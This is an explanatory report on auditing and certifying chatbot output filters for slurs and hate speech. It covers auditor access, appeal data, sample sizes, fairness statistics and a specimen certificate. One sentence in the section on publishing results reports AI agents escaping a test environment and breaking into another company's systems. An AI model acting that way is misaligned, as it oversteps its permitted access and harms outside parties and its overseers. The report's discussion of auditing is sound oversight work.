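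A slower, more capable model can replace the reviewer, as in OpenAI's two-stage system. This shortens the wait but adds computing costs, and the second model also makes errors.

People who review texts after the conversation can still improve a filter if the company retrains it on their labels. Markov and colleagues gave annotators a mixture of random texts, texts that the current model had flagged, and texts on which it was least certain. About 3.1% of the texts chosen this way were hateful, compared with 0.17% of a purely random sample. The flagged texts also show which harmless texts the filter blocks, but only the random ones are likely to reveal abuse that it confidently lets through.

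## What access does an independent auditor need?

An audit systematically examines a system against stated questions or criteria. The access an auditor needs depends on what they want to claim. To report how often a filter errs on a fixed set of texts, they only need to send it those texts and know that it is running at the same threshold it uses for users. To report how often it wrongly blocks replies in actual use, they need much more access, because the evidence is in the blocked replies, which users never saw.

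| Claim | Access needed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The filter wrongly blocks 3% of the acceptable texts in a test set and misses 20% of the others | A way to send texts straight to the filter, and the threshold in use | Both rates change with the threshold |
| The filter blocks one dialect more often than another | The same, with enough queries to test many matched pairs | The gap is a difference between two averages of the filter's decisions |
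| Most replies that the filter blocks in actual use break the policy | A random sample of blocked replies, with the conversations around them | Precision depends on what users ask for and how often the model breaks the policy |
| The filter misses few violations in actual use | A random sample of the replies it let through | Records of blocks contain no misses |
| The filter, and not the model, withheld a reply | A log of which part of the product acted, or the power to switch the filter off | Refusals and blocks can look identical to a user |
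| A particular cause explains the errors | Scores by category, the written policy, and perhaps the training data | Two filters can make the same error for different reasons |
| The results still apply | Version identifiers for the filter, policy, threshold and chatbot model, and notice of changes | Changing any of these can change the error rates |

The auditor can also use the two samples of live replies together to calculate the false-positive rate in actual use. The auditor should draw the samples, or watch the company do it, because a company that picks the replies can leave out the embarrassing ones. The company must also have kept the blocked replies, because resending a user's request produces a different reply.

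An auditor can often use category scores to explain an error without seeing the training data. For example, the scores can show that a filter blocked a story about disability because it classified the story as self-harm. But researchers needed the labelled tweets to trace the bias against African American English to the annotators.

### How far black-box access goes

With black-box access, an auditor can only send texts to a system and see its answers. This was enough for the audit of five commercial moderation services, and for Shukla and colleagues to show that Twitch's filter reacts to slurs more than to hateful meaning. In both cases, the auditors could choose which text the filter judged.

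It is harder for an auditor to control the text that a chatbot's output filter receives, because the model writes it. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) asked models to repeat 3,121 Wikipedia pages word for word. This method gives the auditor some control over the output, but the model can refuse. About 70% of GPT-4.1's refusals cited the length of the page, although it had repeated longer pages.

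The researchers also couldn't test ChatGPT itself, because OpenAI's API gives programmers access to its models but not to the finished product. They imitated it by counting a page as blocked if either the GPT model refused it or OpenAI's separate moderation service flagged it. This is a reasonable guess about how the product works, but an outsider can't confirm it. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) describes the general problem that neither the API nor the public website shows the layers in between, such as personalization and the processing of a finished reply. An output filter is one of those layers, so if its behavior seems to change, an outsider can't tell whether the company changed the filter, the model or the model's instructions.

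Companies also make changes without announcing them. Dai and colleagues repeated their tests through the summer of 2025. OpenAI's moderation service stayed the same between public updates, but GPT-4.1's refusal rate on one Israel-related topic rose from 20% to 60% in two weeks without an announcement. GPT-5's refusal rate for pages about abortion rose from 0% to 20%, a difference of only two pages.

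Querying each page only once can also give misleading results. GPT-4.1 had never refused the page "Anti-abortion movements" in the regular tests, but when the researchers sent it 100 more times, the model refused 75 times. These were refusals, not filter blocks, but an outside auditor would find an unannounced change to a filter's threshold just as hard to identify. Each round of model queries also took about ten days, so a change halfway through would mix two versions in one result.

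A language model's answers can depend on where the user is. Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, sent sensitive statements to language models through connections in 12 countries. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused, evaded or hedged on over 50% of the German political statements when the connection was in India, compared with about 35% in Germany and 29% in Brazil. The true gap could be smaller, because the researchers sent each query only once and half of those statements were a random selection that may have differed between countries. They also measured the models' replies, not a separate filter. Still, an auditor has good reason to test from several countries, or to ask the company whether its settings vary by location.

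### When more queries can replace deeper access

Companies and auditors usually argue about how far inside a system the auditor may look. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) treats this access as one of three resources. The other two are data (the number of queries) and compute (the size of the program the auditor trains to analyze the answers).

Their method starts with an audit task and a measure of success. A researcher with full access then attempts the task with many combinations of the three resources and records the best result for each combination. If two combinations give equally good results, such as many queries with little access and few queries with deep access, an auditor can trade one resource for the other.

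One of their three tasks was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. For a filter, the most useful version covers only acceptable texts. If $f(x)$ is 1 when the filter blocks text $x$ and 0 when it doesn't, the gap between African American English and standard English is

$$\Delta = \left|\,\mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid \text{African American English}] - \mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid \text{standard English}]\,\right|$$

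In the experiments, increasing the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced the average error in the estimated gap between the two false-positive rates by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the analyzing program was large enough. Access to the classifier's internal workings reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03.

The second task was to catch a developer who dishonestly answered some queries with the classifier's response to a different input. An auditor who saw only yes-or-no answers did no better than chance, no matter how many queries the developer allowed. Seeing the raw scores raised the AUC by 0.08 on average, and access to the classifier's internals raised it further.

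A company could cheat on a filter audit more simply by giving the auditor a more lenient filter than its users get. That filter's yes-or-no answers would look normal, so the auditor would need internal records or a way to run the same texts through ordinary accounts and compare the results.

Deeper access also had limits in the third task, detecting lies by language models. Detectors that saw one internal layer of the model and had 100 example conversations did slightly better than detectors that saw only the text of 3,000 (an AUC of 0.92 against 0.90). But the best-equipped detectors fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lies they had not been trained on. A tool trained on a filter's internals to predict its errors on one slur might fail in the same way on another.

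The first two results come from small classifiers that Goyal, Cen and Ho trained on made-up numerical data, and they did not test any text filters. The fairness result probably applies to filters too, because an auditor can calculate the gap between two averages of a filter's decisions from those decisions. The experiments leave out the work of labeling. Their data already included the group, but in a filter audit someone has to judge whether each text is acceptable and confirm its dialect. Researchers could measure the trade-off for filters by running the same experiment on an open guard model such as Qwen3Guard.

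### Four levels of access

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out how much access auditors of the most advanced AI companies should have. It defines four levels of assurance, each supporting more confident conclusions than the one before.

| Level | Main access | Time | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Queries to several versions of a system, some raw scores, the power to switch input and output filters on and off, and an overview of the safeguards | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 |
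| 2. Moderate | Partial access to internals, samples of training and testing logs, records of past incidents, and staff interviews | Months | $1 million or more |
| 3. High | Full access to all models, detailed logs, training data and internal decisions | Several years | Several million dollars a year |
| 4. Very high | Tamper-evident records and short-notice inspections, meant to expose deliberate deception | Continuous | Several million dollars a year |

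The most valuable access for auditing a filter, the ability to turn the output filter off, is already included at the first level. With it off, an auditor can collect the chatbot's replies, including those users would never see, and then run the same replies through the filter. The auditor can then read every reply the filter blocks and distinguish these blocks from the chatbot's own refusals.

The access that Brundage and colleagues list for the first two levels doesn't include a random sample of live replies. Their concerns are misuse, theft and dangerous behavior, which an auditor can largely investigate with invented prompts. A filter audit would also need that sample to find wrong blocks in actual use. The third and fourth levels seem excessive for a filter against slurs, and Brundage and colleagues accept lower levels where a mistaken audit would do less harm.

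The main weakness of the first level is that the auditor mostly accepts the company's statements without checking them. At the second level, the auditor checks that the system under test is the one the public uses. A filter audit should include that check even if it includes nothing else from the second level, because a filter's settings are easy to change.

Brundage and colleagues write that small changes, such as relaxing a filter's threshold or swapping in another safety classifier, can make an audit's findings misleading. They want each certification to list the conditions it depends on, and to lapse or drop to a lower level when one of them changes materially. There is no agreement yet on which changes are material for AI systems in general. For a filter, a new threshold, policy or classifier clearly qualifies, and a new chatbot model should too.

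### What successful appeals can prove

Without reading any replies, an auditor may be able to show that a filter misses its target. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), by three researchers at Meta, explains how a social media platform's appeal records give a minimum for its number of wrongful removals. If the platform reverses a removal after reviewing the same post again under the same rules, it has conceded a mistake, so each successful appeal counts as one wrongful removal.

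Let $D$ be the number of removals, $R$ the number that the platform reversed on appeal, and $\varepsilon$ the share of reversals that were not real concessions, such as goodwill gestures. If $b$ is the largest share of wrongful removals that the platform had promised to allow, it has broken its promise when

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)R}{D} > b$$

In one example, a platform sets a limit of 3% on wrongful removals, then removes a million posts and reverses 47,000 of those removals, or 4.7%. The platform could have stayed within its limit only if more than 36% of the reversals were not real admissions of error.

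Reversals on appeal give a minimum for the number of mistaken removals. The usual objection to appeals data, that people who appeal aren't typical, applies to estimates of the error rate but not to this minimum. If fewer people appeal, the minimum is further below the true number but never above it. The reversals must belong to the same set of removals, and the platform must have fixed its limit in advance without basing it on appeals.

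The method can't show that a filter is good. Suppose the chatbot in the earlier example allowed appeals. Its filter blocks 10,890 replies per million, and 9,990 of those blocks are wrong. If users successfully appealed one wrong block in twenty, there would be about 500 reversals. From these, an auditor could conclude only that at least 4.6% of the blocks were wrong, when the true figure is 92%.

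A company can also lower the number of reversals by granting fewer appeals. If the people who review appeals misread the policy the same way the filter does, they will uphold its mistakes. Agarwal and colleagues add that the method can't assess discrimination and gives less protection to groups who appeal less. A low number of reversals for African American English could mean that the filter handles the dialect well or that its speakers have given up appealing.

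An auditor can use confirmed user reports in the same way to measure misses. If a platform correctly removed a million posts and later confirmed 140,000 it had missed, it caught at most 1,000,000 / 1,140,000 of the violations, or about 88%. The paper is theoretical, and nobody has tested whether real records are complete enough for either calculation.

### Can users appeal a blocked reply?

Agarwal and colleagues cite European Commission figures showing that social media users contested about 165 million moderation decisions over two years and that platforms reversed about 30% of them. It is unclear whether any major chatbot lets users appeal a blocked reply.

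The closest evidence is about AI-generated posts on social media. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found that only two of the platforms it studied, Reddit and X, mentioned appeals in discussing moderation of these posts, and neither explained how it handled appeals. Lipphardt and colleagues cite an earlier study of 14 generative AI tools, whose users complained about mistaken moderation and poor support afterwards.

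Appealing a blocked reply would also be harder than appealing a removed post. People know what they posted, but a chatbot user hasn't seen the blocked reply and can't tell whether the filter was right. The user could still ask for a review, and a reviewer could read the reply if the company had kept it, but few users would probably bother when they can reword the request. Without appeals there are no reversals to count, so a company could report no reversals even if its filter was very inaccurate. User reports work better for offensive replies that the filter missed, because the user has read them.

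### Privacy, trade secrets and evasion

Privacy is the strongest reason for a company to limit access. A random sample of live replies contains users' conversations, which may be about their health, sexuality or legal troubles. Removing names helps, but removing too much would leave labellers without the context they need. For example, a labeller may need to know that a user described herself as a lesbian before judging a slur in her message.

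Auditors could read the sample on the company's premises or on monitored devices, and take away only counts. Brundage and colleagues recommend both arrangements for sensitive material and point to company mergers, where separate teams examine confidential records in "clean rooms". For a filter audit, the auditors should include speakers of the dialects and members of the groups concerned, so more strangers would read the conversations than in an ordinary technical review. A small sample, short excerpts and users' consent would reduce the intrusion.

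Trade secrets are easier to protect. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) recommends limiting how long an evaluator can see sensitive technical material and how many queries they can make. OpenAI has similarly given the evaluator Apollo Research limited access to the private reasoning of two of its models. A filter's category scores are much less sensitive, and some companies already supply them to customers.

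The third reason is that people could use the details of a filter to get around it. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026), which examined the social network's published code, accepts that publishing every moderation rule and threshold would help organized groups evade them. That is a good reason not to publish a word list, but an auditor could still see it under a confidentiality agreement with little of that risk. Secrecy also offers limited protection, as an outside researcher showed by recovering entries from Copilot's scrambled list.

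Partial disclosure works only if it includes the parts that determine the outcome. X's public code omits the model that ranks posts and the definitions of the labels that its AI system, Grok, assigns to posts, so outsiders can read much of the code without learning why a post did well or badly. A company could publish its filter's policy, version and error rates, and give the exact threshold and word list only to the auditor.

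Auditors also need to keep their test texts secret, so that a company can't train its filter on them before the next audit. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on an auditor's tests without permission. They also suggest planting distinctive texts in the test set, so that auditors can later tell whether a model was trained on it.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

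Companies that choose their own auditors tend to get favorable results, and Brundage and colleagues note that this practice has repeatedly caused problems in other industries. They say that payment must never depend on the findings, but that this isn't enough because an auditor may still hope for more work. Other safeguards include disclosing financial ties, limiting how much of an auditor's income comes from one client, and requiring a waiting period before staff move between auditor and client. At their third level, someone other than the audited company must pay for the audit. A shared fund that assigns auditors to companies would meet this requirement for filters as well.

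Auditors with only black-box access may not need the company's permission or money. Shukla and colleagues, for example, set up their own Twitch streams. But these auditors can lose their accounts for breaking the terms of service, because testing a slur filter looks much like abuse. Brundage and colleagues therefore want companies and lawmakers to protect researchers who test systems in good faith and follow published rules.

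Goyal, Cen and Ho describe a range of arrangements. At one end, a few evaluators work inside companies and have deep access. At the other, a much larger group works outside, with less access and more independence. Audits of filters could use both. An insider can read the blocked replies, and outsiders can use ordinary accounts to check that the public gets the same filter.

### Who may publish the results

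Access is of little use to the public if the company can suppress the auditor's findings. In 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Goyal, Cen and Ho, in the only outside investigation, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

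If the contract lets the company redact non-public information, the company could remove the audit's findings, because a false-positive rate measured from confidential replies is non-public until someone publishes it. The contract should therefore list what the company may redact, such as users' words, the word list and the filter's exact threshold, and guarantee that error rates for each group and dialect will be published.

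Brundage and colleagues propose that the company's board, and sometimes regulators, receive the full report, while the public receives a summary that the auditor confirms is fair. The company could correct factual errors before publication, and an arbitrator would settle disputes over redactions. The public summary should state what access the company refused. If it refused without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues propose that the auditor draw an unfavorable conclusion, as financial auditors do when a client withholds records.

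## How would an auditor show that a filter meets a standard?

An auditor might find that a filter wrongly blocks 2% of a set of texts without deciding whether 2% is good enough. In certification, an independent body makes that judgment by stating that a named version of the filter meets a published standard. The body gives the statement an expiry date and checks later that it is still true.

### What certification adds to an audit

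*ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes collecting evidence from vouching for the result. Tests and audits supply the evidence. Someone then reviews it and decides whether the product meets the requirements. A manufacturer that vouches for its own product issues a supplier's declaration, which generally suits cases where a failure would do little harm or where penalties and recalls work well. Only an independent body can issue a certification. A company might reasonably declare for itself that its filter stops swearing, but seek certification that the filter treats dialects equally.

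Buyers also need to know what the certificate covers. A product certificate covers the filter itself, while a management-system certificate covers the company's procedures. A company could hold the second kind and still run a filter that blocks far too much text written in dialect.

Carnahan and Phelps prefer standards that specify performance to standards that specify a design. For example, a standard for water pipes should state the pressure a pipe must withstand, not require copper. A standard for filters would set error rates and a way of measuring them, and let the company choose between a word list and a guard model. A standard must also cover everything that matters. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a safety standard for coffee pots that covers the cord but not the heating element. A filter standard that tested only short posts would have the same defect, because chatbots also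 write stories.

ISO/IEC 17065 is the international standard for bodies that certify products. The *ISO/IEC 17065 Sample Checklist* (2021) from IAS, which accredits certifiers, goes through its rules clause by clause. A certifier may not design or maintain the product, or sell its clients advice on designing it, so a consultancy that helps a company repair its filter can't certify the result. The person who decides whether to grant the certificate must not have carried out the evaluation.

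### How many cases are enough?

Suppose a filter makes no wrong blocks on 300 acceptable texts. Its true false-positive rate could still be above zero, because a filter that rarely errs will often get through 300 texts by luck. If the true rate is $p$ and the texts are independent, the chance of a clean run is $(1-p)^{300}$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

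The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of texts gives nearly the same answer, so the auditor needs about 3,000 texts with no errors to support a limit of 0.1%. The same calculation works for the rate of misses if the test uses texts that break the policy.

A test that allows no errors often fails good filters. A filter with a true wrong-block rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would get through 300 texts without a wrong block only 22% of the time. With about 1,700 texts, the auditor could allow ten wrong blocks and still conclude that the rate is below 1%. The same filter would then pass about three times in four.

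These figures assume that each text is a separate piece of evidence, which isn't true of texts from the same template. If a filter wrongly blocks one sentence about a gay neighbor, it will probably block the same sentence about a Muslim neighbor. With $m$ texts per template and a correlation of $r$ between the filter's decisions on them, $n$ texts are worth only about

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)r}$$

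independent ones. If 300 texts come from 20 templates and $r$ is 0.2, they are worth about 79, and a clean run supports a bound of only 3.7%. Sabadin and colleagues met this problem in their tests of five filters in eleven languages. They had about 140 statements of implicit hate per language, but only about 20 templates, and they point out that the number of templates limited their precision.

### Comparing two groups

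It takes more texts to show that a filter treats two groups differently than to measure one error rate. Suppose a filter wrongly blocks 2% of acceptable texts in standard English and 4% of those in African American English. The number of texts needed in each group is

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2} = \frac{7.85 \times 0.058}{0.0004} \approx 1{,}140$$

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%. The 0.84 sets the test's power at 80%, so it would detect a real difference of this size four times in five. With 300 texts per group, the power would be only about 30%, and an auditor would usually fail to notice that the filter blocked the dialect twice as often.

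Adding more standard English texts to an audit doesn't make its estimate for dialect more precise. With 100 dialect texts and a rate of 4%, the margin of error for dialect is nearly 4 percentage points. For this reason, *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026) proposes measuring the size of a fairness audit by the minimum number of samples from each group.

Matched pairs can reduce the number. When the same content appears in both varieties, the results fall into four groups:

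| | Standard version blocked | Standard version passed |
|---|---|---|
| Dialect version blocked | $a$ | $b$ |
| Dialect version passed | $c$ | $d$ |

The two false-positive rates are $(a+b)/n$ and $(a+c)/n$, so they differ by $(b-c)/n$. Both versions in a matched pair cover the same subject, so this difference can't come from one dialect's sample happening to contain more texts on sensitive subjects, as it could with two separate samples.

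McNemar's test uses only the pairs on which the filter's two decisions differ:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

If dialect makes no difference, the pairs in which the filter blocks only one version should split about evenly, and a $\chi^2$ above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. Suppose an auditor tests 590 pairs. The filter blocks both versions of 9 pairs, only the dialect version of 15, and only the standard version of 3. The false-positive rates are again about 4% for dialect and 2% for standard, and $\chi^2$ is $12^2/18 = 8$, which is strong evidence of a difference.

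The number of pairs needed for 80% power is roughly $7.85$ times the share of pairs on which the filter's decisions differ, divided by the squared difference in rates. If the decisions differ on 3% of pairs, the auditor needs about 590 pairs, or 1,180 texts instead of 2,280. If the filter's decisions on the two versions were unrelated, they would differ on nearly 6% of pairs, and the auditor would need about 1,140 pairs, which is again 2,280 texts.

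Kim and colleagues used McNemar's test to compare filters on image requests in standard English and in dialect. When fewer than 25 pairs had different decisions, they switched to an exact version, which treats each such pair as a coin toss. In the example above, the chance of a split at least as lopsided as 15 to 3 is under 1%.

### Failing to find a gap is not enough

A small test can easily fail to detect a large bias. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) warns that a subgroup of only a few samples may give no conclusive evidence of bias, however large the disparity looks. For example, suppose a filter blocks the dialect version of 5 pairs out of 20 and none of the standard versions, a gap of 25 percentage points. If the filter were equally likely to block either version, all five blocks would fall on the same side about 6% of the time, so the result misses the usual 5%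 cut-off for significance. A standard that required only "no significant difference" would therefore make it easier for a company to pass a biased filter by running a small test.

The standard should instead require evidence that the gap is below a stated limit. The auditor calculates a confidence interval for the gap, and the filter passes only if the top of the interval is under the limit. A filter tested on too little dialect text therefore fails until the auditor tests it on more.

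*Same Model, Different People* (2026) gives a practical reason to avoid verdicts close to the pass mark. The researchers repeated fairness audits, mostly of models that make predictions from tables of personal records, while changing numerical settings such as how precisely the computer stored numbers. The pass mark was a gap of 0.05. Changing the settings changed 6 of the 17 verdicts whose interval contained the pass mark and none of the other 43. However, the researchers made this split after seeing the results, and verdicts on whether groups were equivalent changed on both sides of it. A certificate should therefore record the numerical settings, even when the result looks clear.

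### The gap between the best- and worst-served groups

An auditor comparing many groups may want to report the difference between the highest and lowest error rates. Sabadin and colleagues recommend making this gap a main result but show that chance inflates it, because some group will have the highest measured error rate even if the filter treats them all the same.

Suppose ten groups each have 100 acceptable texts and a true false-positive rate of 10%. Each measured rate then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.1 \times 0.9/100}$, or 3 percentage points. The highest and lowest of the ten rates are typically about three standard deviations apart, so chance alone produces an expected gap of 9.2 points. The table shows how the simulated gap changes with the size of the test.

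| Texts per group | 2 groups | 5 groups | 10 groups | 20 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.4 points | 6.9 | 9.2 | 11.1 |
| 400 | 1.7 points | 3.5 | 4.6 | 5.6 |
| 800 | 1.2 points | 2.5 | 3.3 | 4.0 |

The usual way to put an interval around the gap between the highest and lowest rates is the bootstrap, which recalculates the gap on many random resamples of the data. It doesn't work here because the gap can't be negative, so in the paper's simulations the interval never included a true gap of zero. When the true gap was 10 points, intervals that should have included it 95% of the time did so only 64% to 76% of the time.

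Sabadin and colleagues instead compare the observed gap with what chance would produce. The auditor pools the filter's decisions on all the acceptable texts, shuffles them, and reassigns them to the groups, keeping each group the same size. Any gap that remains is due to chance. The auditor repeats this thousands of times to find the gap expected by chance and how often chance produces one as large as the observed gap. If the texts come from templates, the auditor has to shuffle whole templates.

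The larger version of the guard model Qwen3Guard wrongly flagged between 20% and 31% of harmless cases, depending on the language. That gap of 11.2 points is about what chance would produce, since shuffling gave an average gap of 11.6. The gap in missed implicit hate was 68.6 points, compared with 23.5 expected by chance, so the filter protected speakers of some languages much less than others.

Shuffling corrects for chance but not for texts about one group being harder to judge. Sabadin and colleagues also recommend reporting the worst-served group's error rate with its own interval, which is more useful to members of that group than the gap between groups.

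For a baseline error rate of 10%, they calculate that about 200 texts per group give 80% power to detect a group whose rate is 10 points higher, and about 800 to detect one whose rate is 5 points higher. An auditor needs one set of texts this size to measure wrong blocks and another to measure misses, so testing ten groups for a 5-point difference takes about 16,000 labelled texts. Testing stories separately from short replies doubles that.

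### Where to set the pass mark

The simplest pass mark is an absolute limit, such as blocking no more than 3% of acceptable texts in any group. This directly measures how often users in each group would have acceptable texts blocked. But a filter could meet the limit while blocking 3% of acceptable texts in a dialect and 0.1% of those in standard English.

A limit of one percentage point on the difference would catch that filter, but it would still allow rates of 1.1% and 0.1%, where the filter wrongly blocks the dialect eleven times as often. A limit on the ratio would catch that too, but ratios are unreliable when errors are rare. If a filter wrongly blocks three of 1,000 dialect texts and one of 1,000 standard English texts, the ratio is 3, and one more error in standard English would halve it. A ratio also ignores how high the two rates are. The better rule is to limit both the rate for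 every group and the difference between groups, and to publish the ratio as well.

Each limit has to apply to a specified kind of text, because a 3% limit could be easy to meet on answers to simple instructions and impossible on HateCheck's harmless cases.

A standard also needs a limit on misses, or a filter that blocks nothing could pass. Both limits must apply to the same version of the filter at the same threshold. Otherwise a company could submit a lenient setting for one test and a strict one for the other. The miss limit should also apply to each group separately, so that a company can't reduce wrong blocks of a dialect by letting through abuse written in it.

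If a filter must be shown to meet every limit with 95% confidence, one that exceeds any limit has at most about a 5% chance of passing. But a good filter that meets 20 limits, with an independent 90% chance of passing the test for each, would pass all 20 tests only 12% of the time. Larger samples make good filters more likely to pass without weakening the standard.

Britain has taken a different approach for tools that detect terrorism and child sexual abuse material. Under a draft from its communications regulator, Ofcom's *Minimum Standards of Accuracy in the Detection of Terrorism and CSEA Content* (2026), developers answer questions about their product, and an assessor gives each answer 5 points for robust evidence, 1 for evidence with notable limitations, or 0. The product needs 80% of the available points on performance metrics, 40% on every other objective, and 60% on each of four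 principles, including fairness. The government published the final text in September as *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026).

Those percentages measure the strength of the evidence, not how often the product is right. The draft sets no maximum error rate. If an objective on bias had five questions, a developer could reach 40% with strong answers to two and nothing on the other three, provided the rest of the fairness section brought the section's total up to 60%. This approach suits a standard that covers many kinds of technology, but a chatbot's users wouldn't learn from it how often the filter blocks their dialect.

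### Keeping the test secret and current

Like any auditor, a certifier has to keep its test texts secret. In December 2024, Ofcom set out how it might test detection products itself, though it later decided not to recommend such tests. It proposed withholding the test data from developers and drawing it from several sources in fixed proportions. The data would include extra "near-neighbours", harmless items that resemble the illegal ones. A filter test also needs extra near-neighbours, such as counter-speech and friendly uses of slurs.

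Only the test texts need to be secret. The certifier can publish the policy, the instructions to labellers, the number of texts of each kind and a few examples, so that outsiders can judge whether the test is fair.

Repeated attempts can make even a secret test unreliable. A filter exactly at a limit has a 5% chance of passing by luck, so its chance of passing at least once in ten independent attempts is 40%. The company also learns something from each failure. The certifier should use new texts each time, limit the number of attempts, and publish how many the company made.

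Tests also go out of date because harmful vocabulary changes quickly, so Sabadin and colleagues recommend refreshing them on a schedule. A new test may be easier or harder than the old one, and the certifier can check this by running an unchanged open filter on both. If that filter's false-positive rate rises from 4% on the old test to 6% on the new one, the new texts are probably harder, and a similar rise for the certified filter doesn't mean that it has got worse.

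### Contested labels

Wrong labels can make a strict limit meaningless. If 1% of the texts labelled acceptable actually break the policy, a perfect filter would block them, appear to have a false-positive rate of 1%, and fail a limit of 0.5%.

To correct errors in the labels, reviewers should recheck a mixture of blocked and passed texts without knowing the filter's decisions. Rechecking only the texts where the filter and the label disagree favors the filter, because it corrects labels that wrongly counted against the filter but leaves alone those that wrongly counted for it.

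Some texts will remain in dispute because the policy is unclear. According to IAS, ISO/IEC 17065 requires that impartial and technically competent people write any explanation of how a standard applies, and that the certifier supply it on request. For a filter, these explanations would be rulings on borderline texts. If the company appeals a ruling, someone who had no part in the original decision must decide the appeal or approve the outcome.

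An auditor shouldn't count texts on which labellers still disagree when deciding whether a filter passes. Leaving these texts out makes the test easier, so the certificate should state how many there were and how many the filter blocked. Where labellers agree no better than chance, as they did on reclaimed uses of the n-word, the auditor can't certify a reliable error rate, and the certificate should not cover that use.

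### Retesting after an update

Under ISO/IEC 17065, a company must tell the certifier without delay about changes that may affect whether its product still meets the requirements. The certifier then decides whether to repeat the evaluation, and can suspend or withdraw the certificate. In its response to the British proposals, the company Cyacomb asked for guidance on what would take a product outside its accreditation (Ofcom, *Consideration of additional stakeholder responses to our December 2024 Technology Notices Consultation*, 2026).

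For an output filter, the standard could settle this in advance:

| Change | What the auditor repeats |
|---|---|
| Threshold | Recalculates the error rates from saved scores, without new labels |
| Filter model or word list | Runs the old and new versions on the same texts, then tests the new one on fresh texts |
| Written policy | Relabels the texts that the new wording affects and recalculates the error rates |
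| Chatbot model | Collects and labels new replies, because a new model may use different vocabulary |

Running two versions on the same texts produces matched pairs, so McNemar's test can also show whether an update made the filter worse.

A certifier shouldn't depend entirely on the company to report changes. Brundage and colleagues recommend combining periodic deep reviews with reviews after major changes and continuous automated monitoring. A simple monitor would send the filter the same 300 texts every day and compare its decisions with the previous day's. If an update changed 1% of the filter's decisions on texts of that kind, the monitor would have a 95% chance of detecting at least one change. Comparing the filter's scores as well would reveal smaller updates.

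### A specimen certificate

ISO/IEC 17065 requires a certificate to identify the certifier, the client, the date, the scope and any expiry date. Its definition of scope, reproduced in *Scope of certification* by the EU's railway agency (ERA), covers the product, the certification scheme and the standard with its publication date. The certificate below includes these details for an imaginary filter. The companies, standard and results are also invented.

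| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Certifier | Northmoor Assurance, 4 Mill Lane, Leeds |
| Client | Juniper Chat, 18 Harbour Street, Bristol |
| Product | Juniper output filter, version 2.4, with the J-7 chatbot model |
| Policy | Version 5: prohibits demeaning uses of slurs and discriminatory statements; allows swearing |
| Threshold and numerical settings | Recorded in the confidential report |
| Scheme and standard | Northmoor Filter Scheme; Output Filter Standard 1, published January 2027 |
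| Granted and expires | March 1, 2027; February 29, 2028 |
| Covers | Replies in English of up to 1,000 words |
| Excludes | Reclaimed uses of the n-word, dialects other than African American English, other languages, and refusals by the chatbot |
| Contested texts left out | 140 with reclaimed slurs, of which the filter blocked 63 |
| Attempts | Two; the filter failed the first on reclaimed slurs |
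| Later checks | Daily monitoring with 300 fixed texts; 1,000 new replies every three months |
| Ends early if | The filter, policy, threshold or chatbot model changes without a retest |
| Authorized by | A. Okafor, who took no part in the evaluation |

The filter passes only if the 95% upper bound is within the limit for every test. For the matched pairs, the upper bound on the gap is approximately

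$$\frac{b-c}{n} + 1.645\,\frac{\sqrt{(b+c)-(b-c)^2/n}}{n}$$

If the filter blocked only the dialect version in 14 of 2,000 pairs and only the standard version in 6, the result would be 0.8 percentage points.

The auditor also tested 800 acceptable texts about each of ten identity groups. False-positive rates ranged from 1.0% to 3.1%, a gap of 2.1 points. Shuffling the group labels produced an average gap of 1.5 points, and 8% of shuffles produced a gap at least as large as the one observed. The standard therefore bases its pass mark on the worst-served group's own rate.

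If one reply in a thousand breaks the policy, about half of the filter's blocks would be wrong even with a false-positive rate of only 0.1%.

| Test | Texts | Errors | Rate | 95% upper bound | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable replies from live traffic | 3,000 | 3 wrong blocks | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| Harmless swearing | 600 | 3 wrong blocks | 0.5% | 1.3% | 2% |
| Acceptable texts in African American English | 2,000 | 30 wrong blocks | 1.5% | 2.0% | 3% |
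| Gap from matched standard English texts | 2,000 pairs | 14 against 6 | 0.4 points | 0.8 points | 1 point |
| Acceptable texts about the worst-served identity group | 800 | 25 wrong blocks | 3.1% | 4.3% | 5% |
| Reclaimed uses of "queer" and the f-word | 600 | 42 wrong blocks | 7% | 9% | 10% |
| Demeaning uses of slurs | 800 | 24 misses | 3% | 4.2% | 5% |
| Discriminatory statements without slurs | 800 | 144 misses | 18% | 20% | 25% |
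| Policy-breaking texts in African American English | 800 | 88 misses | 11% | 13% | 15% |

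## What do existing rules already require?

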